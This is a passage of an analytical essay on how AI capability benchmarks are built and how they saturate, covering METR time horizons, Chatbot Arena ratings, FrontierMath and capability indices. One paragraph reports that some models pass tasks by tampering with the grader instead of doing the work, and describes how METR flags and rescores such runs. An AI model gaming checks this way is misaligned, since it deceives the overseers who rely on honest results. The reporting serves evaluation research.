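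Experts usually know when a question is beyond them, but an accuracy score doesn't measure this ability. Models taking HLE also have to state how confident they are in each answer. The calibration error is roughly the gap between their stated confidence and the share of their answers that are right. All the models in the original paper had errors above 70 points. By May 2026 the four highest-scoring models on Scale AI's leaderboard had errors between 38 and 51, so they still gave many wrong answers with confidence.

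Requiring numerical answers limits what FrontierMath can show. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that problems with numerical answers tend to require less creativity than problems that ask for a proof. Its author had helped select problems for mathematics competitions and found it surprisingly hard to write creative ones with numerical answers. A model can also find the right number from a pattern or a calculation without being able to prove it, whereas mathematicians usually have to prove their results.

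*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested models on 68 problems that human mathematicians had not solved when the test was built. The same GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, so a model can get an almost perfect exam score and still be far from able to settle open questions on demand. The result doesn't show that Astra is worse than an expert, because no expert had solved any of the problems either.

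Tom Adamczewski, who develops tests at Epoch AI, says that in 2020 he would have expected a model that scored 50% on GPQA to affect the economy much more than such models did. He suspects that long, messy tasks lose something essential when builders turn them into test questions. Burnham replies that people read too much into the exams, and that the enormous investment in AI since then suggests the scores did point to something important. But investment reflects what people expect of AI, so it doesn't resolve Adamczewski's doubt about what AI can already do at work.

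In *RIP classic benchmarks*, Epoch AI concludes that the method behind these exams no longer works, because too few questions are now text-only, quick to answer, easy to grade and still easier for human experts than for models. Epoch AI suggests giving up one of these conditions, for example by using images or setting much longer tasks, and accepts that such tests will take more time and money to build.

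## Task time horizons: scoring systems by the length of work they can finish

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, has tested models on much longer tasks since March 2025, and it reports results as a length of time instead of the percentage other tests use. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon. METR expects a model with a two-hour horizon to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours describe the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI systems usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

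### From timed people to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built the first version from 170 tasks in three groups:

- 66 single-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script
- 97 software tasks that take from 1 minute to 30 hours, from a collection called HCAST
- 7 machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each, from a collection called RE-Bench

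One nine-minute task is to find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to write code for graphics chips so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster. Software scores every task.

The researchers then hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Almost all attempts at the shortest tasks succeeded, but only 286 of 558 attempts at the two groups of longer tasks did.

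A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For times of 1, 2 and 8 hours, the ordinary average is 3.7 hours and the geometric mean is 2.5. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths.

Each AI agent attempted every task about eight times. The researchers counted each attempt as a success or a failure and fitted this curve to each agent's results:

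P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of *t* lowers the log-odds of success by *b*.

The method assumes that tasks are harder for AI if they take people longer. The data mostly support this, as the logarithm of the time people took accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' success rates.

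### A worked example

On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two numbers determine the whole curve. An 80% chance of success has log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Going from 289 minutes down to 27 takes log₂(289/27) = 3.42 halvings. The slope *b* is therefore 1.386/3.42, or about 0.405, and the curve gives these chances of success:

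| Task length in human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

The curve for Opus 4.5 is unusually flat. Its 80% horizon was nearly 11 times shorter than its 50% horizon. For the models in the original paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter, which implies a slope between 0.54 and 0.69. The flatness may be partly noise, because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours.

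A system with a 50% horizon of a given length can succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon on the original suite was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest.

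METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could make a 99% score impossible.

### Why an open scale still runs out

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To measure it, METR needs tasks long enough that the model often fails. A horizon can be a day, a month or a year, but METR's hardest tasks in early 2026 took people about 30 hours.

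Suppose a suite ends with ten tasks of 16 hours each, and *b* is 0.5. A model that passes six of them has log-odds of 0.405 at 16 hours, so its horizon is 0.405/0.5 = 0.81 doublings longer than that, or 28 hours. Seven passes would put the horizon at 52 hours, and eight at 109 hours. If the model passes all ten, these tasks set no upper limit on its horizon.

The horizon also depends on the slope, *b*. With seven passes, the horizon is 70 hours if *b* is 0.4 and 37 hours if *b* is 0.7. In a real fit, the shorter tasks help to estimate the slope, but the horizon still depends on extending the curve past the longest task.

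Claude Opus 4.6 reached this range in February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR gives its horizon as about 12 hours but does not take that figure literally. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, or 11 to 16 months of progress at the rates METR was then reporting. Cotra's colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

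As a time-horizon test saturates, the estimates for the best models therefore spread out instead of bunching together as scores do on MMLU. A jump on the chart can then look like faster progress when much of it is noise.

METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as "nearly saturated" weeks after METR enlarged it. In May METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* repeated the warning, but reported that many close observers still took the result as a sign of surprisingly rapid progress. Sixteen hours is well within Opus 4.6's interval, so the two results don't show which model is better.

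Because there are few failures at the top, the horizon is also sensitive to cheating. Some models pass tasks without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the grader. METR uses software and AI models to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review and rescore where necessary.

Suppose the model in the example of ten 16-hour tasks passes six without cheating, cheats on two and fails two. Its horizon is 28 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 73 hours if it drops those two tasks, and 109 hours if it counts cheating as success. Counting cheating as failure may be too strict, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly. METR published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, based on different ways of scoring cheating.

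### How the measurement changed

| Date | Change | Reported doubling time of the best models' horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | First suite, with 170 tasks | About 7 months since 2019 |
| January 2026 | Version 1.1, with 228 tasks | 131 days since 2023, or 89 days since 2024 |
| March 2026 | Correction to the curve fitting | – |
| November 2026 | New suite with much longer tasks | About 3.6 months |

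The first study covered models from GPT-2, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to OpenAI's o3, which METR added in a revision and estimated at 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this growth rate more than the horizon of any single model, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon without changing the growth rate.

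For version 1.1, METR removed 15 of the original tasks, revised 53 and added 73. It removed or revised tasks mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, lowering its upper end from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The new tasks also changed the horizons themselves:

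| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

Estimated horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones. GPT-5's went from 16 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 to 59 times. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models were the same.

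METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and acknowledges having no strict rule for choosing them. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weak evidence of stability because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

METR also switched to different software for running the agents. On the original tasks, this lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. Both changes are small compared with the confidence intervals, but a task-by-task comparison showed that o3 and GPT-4o did better with the old software. A horizon therefore measures a model and its software together, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores do.

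In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that pulls the slope of a fitted curve towards zero. Too strong a penalty makes the curve too flat. For a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to a 50% success rate at a longer task length, which overstates the horizon. Becker remembered the estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, and two days after the correction Cotra gave it as about 12. If the correction explains the whole difference, the mistake had added about a fifth to the horizon.

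The new suite followed on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). This is halfway between METR's two January figures. The suite adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

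Adding longer tasks that the best models fail lets METR again put an upper limit on those models' time horizons. But the longer the task, the harder it is to measure how long a person would need, and a month-long task means about 167 hours of work. Lee doubts that METR could find experienced programmers to spend several weeks on a test task, even if it could afford them, because many would have to leave their jobs.

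### How good are the human times?

METR already relied heavily on estimates before November. In version 1.1, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, one fewer than in the original suite. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR lacked valid human timings for 29% of the tasks across the whole suite. Measured times are therefore scarcest among the long tasks, which matter most for the best models.

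METR treats the human time for each task as exact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in these times, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

METR also leaves out the people who failed. Some might have finished if they had kept going, but more slowly than the others. Accounting for their attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

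None of these changes altered the doubling time by as much as 10%. If METR's testers were all twice as fast as typical programmers, every task would take a typical programmer twice as long as METR recorded. Every horizon would then double, but the doubling time would stay the same.

An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose the best horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, doubling every four months. If METR gave the eight-hour tasks to its strongest testers, a typical programmer might have needed 16 hours for them. The horizon would then have risen from 1 hour to 16, doubling every three months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the available data and asked METR for more data.

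Critics also object to METR's choice of human participants. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin calls them an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

How long a task takes someone may depend more on how well they know the project than on how skilled they are. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

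METR accepts this limit and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. If the same ratio held for other tasks, Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon would equal between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work for someone who knew the project well. METR took the ratio from a small set of problems in its own code, so it may be quite different elsewhere.

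### When a doubling means little

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models by estimating from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time. They allowed each task to be easier or harder than expected for its length and gave all models the same slope. Their version was better than METR's at predicting results left out of the fit.

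For these models, task difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time a person needed, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A small improvement could therefore extend a model's horizon across most of that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

On version 1.1, the best horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 in 2023 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, or 6.5 doublings. About three of those doublings were below 30 minutes, where doublings are easier to achieve.

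But growth was also fast above that mark. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, released nine months later, which is a doubling every 3.7 months. This estimate is rough because it uses only two models, both with wide intervals, but the flat stretch can't explain the increase. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

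### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin's main objection is that the tasks are so unlike real work that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He cites differences that Kwa and colleagues listed themselves. Software can score every task, which rules out most work that calls for taste or judgement. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and seldom faces serious consequences for a mistake.

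Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at about the same rate on messier tasks as on cleaner ones, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

If that holds for real work, AI becomes able to do messy tasks a roughly constant time after comparable tidy ones, and the trend is still useful for forecasting. But even the messiest tasks in the suite were scored automatically, so the comparison covers only the tidier end of real work. METR later found that agents did much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when software scored it.

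METR has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though with very different time horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a horizon measured on software doesn't represent AI ability in general.

The November report added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful, but rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. If both statements are correct, a design can pass the bar without being useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

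The change in ratings suggests progress on judgement as well, but three or four verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the report's authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### OpenAI's data on real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at real work given to them by the company's researchers. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

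Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

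In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared these data and similar figures from Google with METR's chart. He found that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He had little data from Anthropic, which redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

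METR had not measured the newest models, so Naam estimated what its chart would show for them. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had tested, each five-point increase on this index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The resulting estimates were nearly 9 hours for OpenAI, against a real horizon of 16 minutes (33 times longer), and about 6 hours for Google, against 9 minutes (41 times longer).

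Part of this gap probably comes from differences in whose work is timed. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on its own researchers, who know the code, METR's contractors might need 5 to 18 times as long for the same work. A 33-fold gap would then shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

Extrapolation may explain another part of the gap. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured, Mythos Preview's, was about 4 hours, only 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. But Mythos Preview was an older model, so measuring the newest ones would probably have given a larger gap.

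Naam also argues that agents improve much more slowly on real work. At 80% success, he finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far less between June and October than METR's trend would predict. One can check this roughly by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's published rates, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
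| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon barely changed, which agrees with Naam. Agents became much better at finishing long tasks some of the time, but the curve of success rate against task length flattened, so they gained little reliability on short tasks. Whether progress on real work matches METR's trend therefore depends largely on the success rate required.

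The 80% figures are less reliable because they extrapolate a curve based on tasks of several hours down to a few minutes. They are close to Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since he adjusted the success rates and this calculation does not.

OpenAI's tasks may also have changed between March and October. METR gives every model on a suite the same tasks, whereas researchers choose what to give agents and may give them harder work as they improve. The success rates would then understate the agents' improvement, or overstate it if researchers instead learned to pick tasks that agents handle well.

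## Other scales without a fixed top score

Time-horizon tests run short of tasks that the best models fail. Other scales without a fixed top score also depend on something in limited supply, such as unsolved problems or voters who can judge the answers.

### Ratings from votes

Chatbot Arena, a website that began at the University of California, Berkeley, ranks models without an answer key. A visitor types a request, two randomly selected anonymous models reply, and the visitor picks the better reply, as Willison (2025) explains in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. The Bradley-Terry model turns these votes into ratings. On the scale that chess players use, a model rated *R*<sub>A</sub> beats one rated *R*<sub>B</sub> with this probability:

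P(A wins) = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400))

Software calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. If model A is rated 70 points above model B, A should win 1/(1 + 10^(−0.175)), or 60%, of the votes between them. The predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change them. The top rating can keep rising as long as new models keep beating older ones.

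A rating based on visitors' votes stops rising when voters can no longer tell which reply is better. Two models that handle everyday requests perfectly will split the votes evenly, even if one is far better at work that few visitors ask for or could judge. Small gaps also take many votes to detect. A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of the time, and it takes about 4,600 votes between the two models to distinguish that from an even split. In games such as chess, the rules decide the winner, so nobody has to judge, but two perfect players would still have equal ratings.

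Companies can also influence the ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. One company tested 27 versions privately. According to a summary of the paper, the study used data from 2 million contests, and selective reporting violates the Bradley-Terry model's assumption of unbiased sampling.

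If all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the top-rated version's score would be about 20 points too high on average. That would make it appear to win 53% of votes against equally good models. If the versions really differed, part of the top version's lead would be real. Rating the released model only on new votes would remove the part due to luck.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It thanked the researchers, said it planned improvements as a result of talking to them, and defended the site's aim of evaluating models on real-world uses. That aim is a good reason to run the site, but using real requests doesn't correct a rating that a company picked from many.

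### Bigger programs

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, makes tasks harder by using bigger programs. The model gets a program's documentation, some example inputs and a copy that it can run but not read. Without internet access, it has to write its own version that matches the original's output exactly. Epoch AI runs hundreds to thousands of tests per program and hides about a third of them, so a model can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table. The model solves a task only if its program passes every test.

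The 25 programs range from simple command-line utilities to software of roughly 100,000 lines of code, such as Apple's configuration language Pkl. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski said the same set-up could in principle extend to projects with tens of millions of lines. Program size is only a rough measure of difficulty, because a long program may consist of many simple commands.

Models had solved much of the test before its release. Adamczewski said that many tasks from the early phase of the project were already saturated. Models could rebuild the reference program of about 16,000 lines for CommonMark, a text-formatting standard, and had made progress on the largest programs but had not finished them. In April 2026 METR announced the preliminary results in Rein's *MirrorCode* (2026), whose subtitle claims that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks.

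The full release followed in June. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks. Opus 4.7's best-known success was rebuilding gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that this took the model 14 hours and estimates that a person without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, though nobody timed a person doing it. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so the task doesn't count as solved under the 100% rule.

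All the programs are open-source, so their code was probably in the models' training data. Models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that they had apparently memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

Epoch AI's regular leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and gives a percentage score for the other 15, so the published score has a maximum. The size of the largest program a model can rebuild has no fixed maximum, but extending that scale requires bigger programs with exact, repeatable output. Bigger programs also make for longer attempts. One attempt at a large program took 19 days, while the leaderboard stops each attempt after seven. If the program were large enough, the next model would be released before the attempt finished.

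Like METR's software tasks, these are tidier than most real work. Models get an exact specification and can run some of the tests as they go, whereas a programmer often has to find out what the customer wants.

### Money

A test can have a model run a simulated business and score the result in money. In Vending-Bench, for example, a model runs a virtual vending machine, orders stock and sets prices, and its score depends on how much the business is worth at the end. Profit still has an upper limit, even if nobody has calculated it, because the simulated customers can spend only so much.

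KellyBench simulates a year of sports betting. *Links for 2026-04-12*, a newsletter post (Axis of Ordinary, 2026), reports that a model takes 500 to 1,000 actions per season. Every model except Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 went bankrupt at least once. Bankruptcy is the lowest possible score, so a model that went bankrupt by narrowly misjudging its bets scores the same as one that went bankrupt by betting at random.

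Luck is a bigger problem because winnings compound. Suppose a bettor wins 55% of even-odds bets and stakes a tenth of its money on each. After a season of 500 bets, it will typically have about 12 times its starting money. But in a third of seasons, it will end with less than 1.3 times or more than 114 times its starting money, with no change in skill. Averaging the logarithm of the result over 25 seasons would reduce this spread to a factor of about 1.6 either way, but each season uses hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

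### Problems nobody has solved

An unsolved problem has no published answer for a model to memorise. It also has no answer key, so the test's builder needs another way to check solutions.

FrontierMath: Open Problems asks for mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy for a program to check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid with 668 rows of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can check a proposed grid in moments by comparing every pair of rows.

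This method excludes most research questions, because they require a proof. A program can also confirm that an object works but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of the problems have no solution that the programs could accept, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

In July 2026 Epoch AI expanded the set to 50 problems. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026) lists five problems removed that year because of flaws in the problems or their checking programs. One was the first problem that AI had solved, a 2019 conjecture described in Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. The people who posed the conjecture had tried and failed to prove it several times, but Epoch AI later decided that it was not notable enough.

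The log lists two problems solved and one removed since the expansion, so at most 47 of the 50 remain open. It has also become difficult to decide whether people or AI solved a problem. One solution was first credited to people because the team couldn't separate its own reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases.

#### The Erdős set

FrontierMath Erdős requires proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model may either prove or disprove each one, so false conjectures are still usable. It gets one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

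A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra scored 3% by solving two of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra also solved the same two problems in every repeat attempt, six out of six for one and four out of four for the other, which makes its lead less likely to be chance.

Astra solved a third problem in the same run. The problem dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked whether the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*, and Astra showed that it need not be. The solution cost $405, however, and Adamczewski and Bloom later disallowed it because it exceeded the limit, which they had set using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices because Astra's were not yet public. The score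 therefore depends on the budget as well as on mathematical ability. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 problems.

Requiring proofs in Lean can also hide ability, because a model may find a correct argument but the money may run out before it finishes the translation. One AI-generated solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

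#### Why a problem works cleanly only once

After someone publishes a solution, a later model may have learned it in training, and solving the problem again is no longer a discovery. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month.

Filtering by training cutoff, as with refreshed pools, still left all 68 problems usable for every model Epoch AI had tested by then. For newer models, Epoch AI plans to drop the solved problems and compare all models on the rest. Because a problem is dropped when anyone solves it, every model tested so far would score zero on the remaining 51. As with adversarial collection, the test would contain only problems that earlier models failed to solve, so a newer model could only match or beat their scores.

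First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released ten questions and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try the questions for a week, and nobody graded the attempts. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a more formal test, in which the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty expert referees read 39 proofs, and at least one proof passed for seven of the ten problems.

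The third batch came out in October. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the five systems tested passed 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 of the ten problems, with GPT-6 Astra second at 7. It warns against combining the second and third batches because the problems and marking rules changed. First Proof also has a fixed maximum, since every problem has a known proof, and the best system was one problem short of it. In practice, First Proof is a refreshed pool that needs new research and new referees for each batch.

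A rerun of the second batch shows why a problem is a weaker test once its answer has been published. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten problems, one with a partial solution. The system had no web access, and the researchers kept the answers out of its solving sessions. But the answers were already public, so the models inside Ansatz might have seen them in training. The researchers also graded the results against the published answers, without the original panel of referees.

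The supply of good problems can shrink quickly. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI announced solutions to at least 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given its agents. Only 127 of the solutions came with code that checks the logic, and OpenAI did not say which problems its agents had failed to solve. A month earlier, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to using open problems to test models. They argued that the practice could end lines of research early without producing new techniques or understanding. If they are right, using up problems in tests may also harm mathematics.

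### One scale from many tests

Most of the benchmarks that feed the Epoch Capabilities Index have a maximum score, but the index has none. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing. In this version, a whole benchmark takes the place of a single exam question, and a model's expected score is:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same shape as METR's and as the Bradley-Terry curve, which uses the opponent's rating instead of the difficulty.

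Say that three models took an easy test, a hard test or both, and that both tests have a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | – | 0 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | – | 73% | 4 |

The scale has no natural zero, so we set the easy test's difficulty at 0. P scored 50% on it, so P's ability is also 0. Q's 88% has log-odds of about 2, so Q's ability is 2. On the hard test, Q's 27% has log-odds of about −1, so that test's difficulty is one unit above Q's ability, at 3. R's 73% on the hard test has log-odds of about 1, so R's ability is 4. P and R are now on the same scale, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts scores of 98% for R on the easy test and about 5% for P on the hard one.

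One shared model isn't enough to determine the hard test's slope. If the slope were 2, the test's difficulty would be 2.5 and R's ability only 3. A second shared model would provide the missing information. If it scored 95% on the easy test, its ability would be about 3, and a score of 50% on the hard test would confirm a slope of 1. The index estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from many models and tests, so the comparison doesn't depend entirely on any single overlap.

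An error in one model's estimated ability still affects the tests and models linked to it. If leaked answers had raised Q's estimated ability from 1 to 2, the hard test's estimated difficulty and R's estimated ability would each be one unit too high, even though R never saw the leaked test. The method also gives each model a single ability estimate, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at programming gets an estimate somewhere in between, and its rank depends on how many tests of each kind the index includes.

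Above all, the index needs tests that the best models haven't saturated. On the hard test, raising a model's ability from 3 to 4 adds 23 percentage points to its score. Raising it from 7 to 8 adds only 1.1 points, from 98.2% to 99.3%, and a few faulty questions would hide the difference. MMLU's effective ceiling is about 93%, so with a slope of 1, even a perfect system would appear to be only 2.6 units above the test's difficulty.

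A harder test helps the index only if some models get informative scores on both it and the older tests. Four of the first five models scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős. A zero shows that the test is far too hard for a model but not by how much, so the estimate of the test's difficulty would depend almost entirely on the two problems Astra solved. If the older tests saturate before more models start to solve Erdős problems, the index will have little data connecting the two ends of its scale.

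## How long each design has lasted

Most AI benchmarks saturate within months, and very good ones last a year or two, according to a speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. This is the impression of people who build tests. Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 text benchmarks to find out why some last longer. They concluded that older and smaller tests are more saturated, that expert-written tests resist saturation better, and that hiding the questions doesn't help, but their data support only some of these conclusions.

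### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had up-to-date public scores, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties and its five highest model scores.

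The saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅, with the standard error of that gap:

R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/√(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m*)

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and at least 0.9 as very high.

The number *m* is the square root of the number of items, a judgement call that matters a great deal. The benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and Akhtar and colleagues did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated just because of their size.

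Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88% on a test with 400 items. With *m* = 20, the standard error is 9.5 points and R is 0.42, which gives a high S of 0.84. Raising *m* to 400 reduces the standard error to 2.1 points and increases R to 1.89, so S falls to 0.03. If both models answered the same items, the standard error under Wang's rule is smaller still, at about 1.5 points, so the four-point lead is probably real. A test can therefore have a high index and still distinguish its first model from its fifth.

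The same recalculation changes most of the examples that Akhtar and colleagues describe in detail:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with the real number of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
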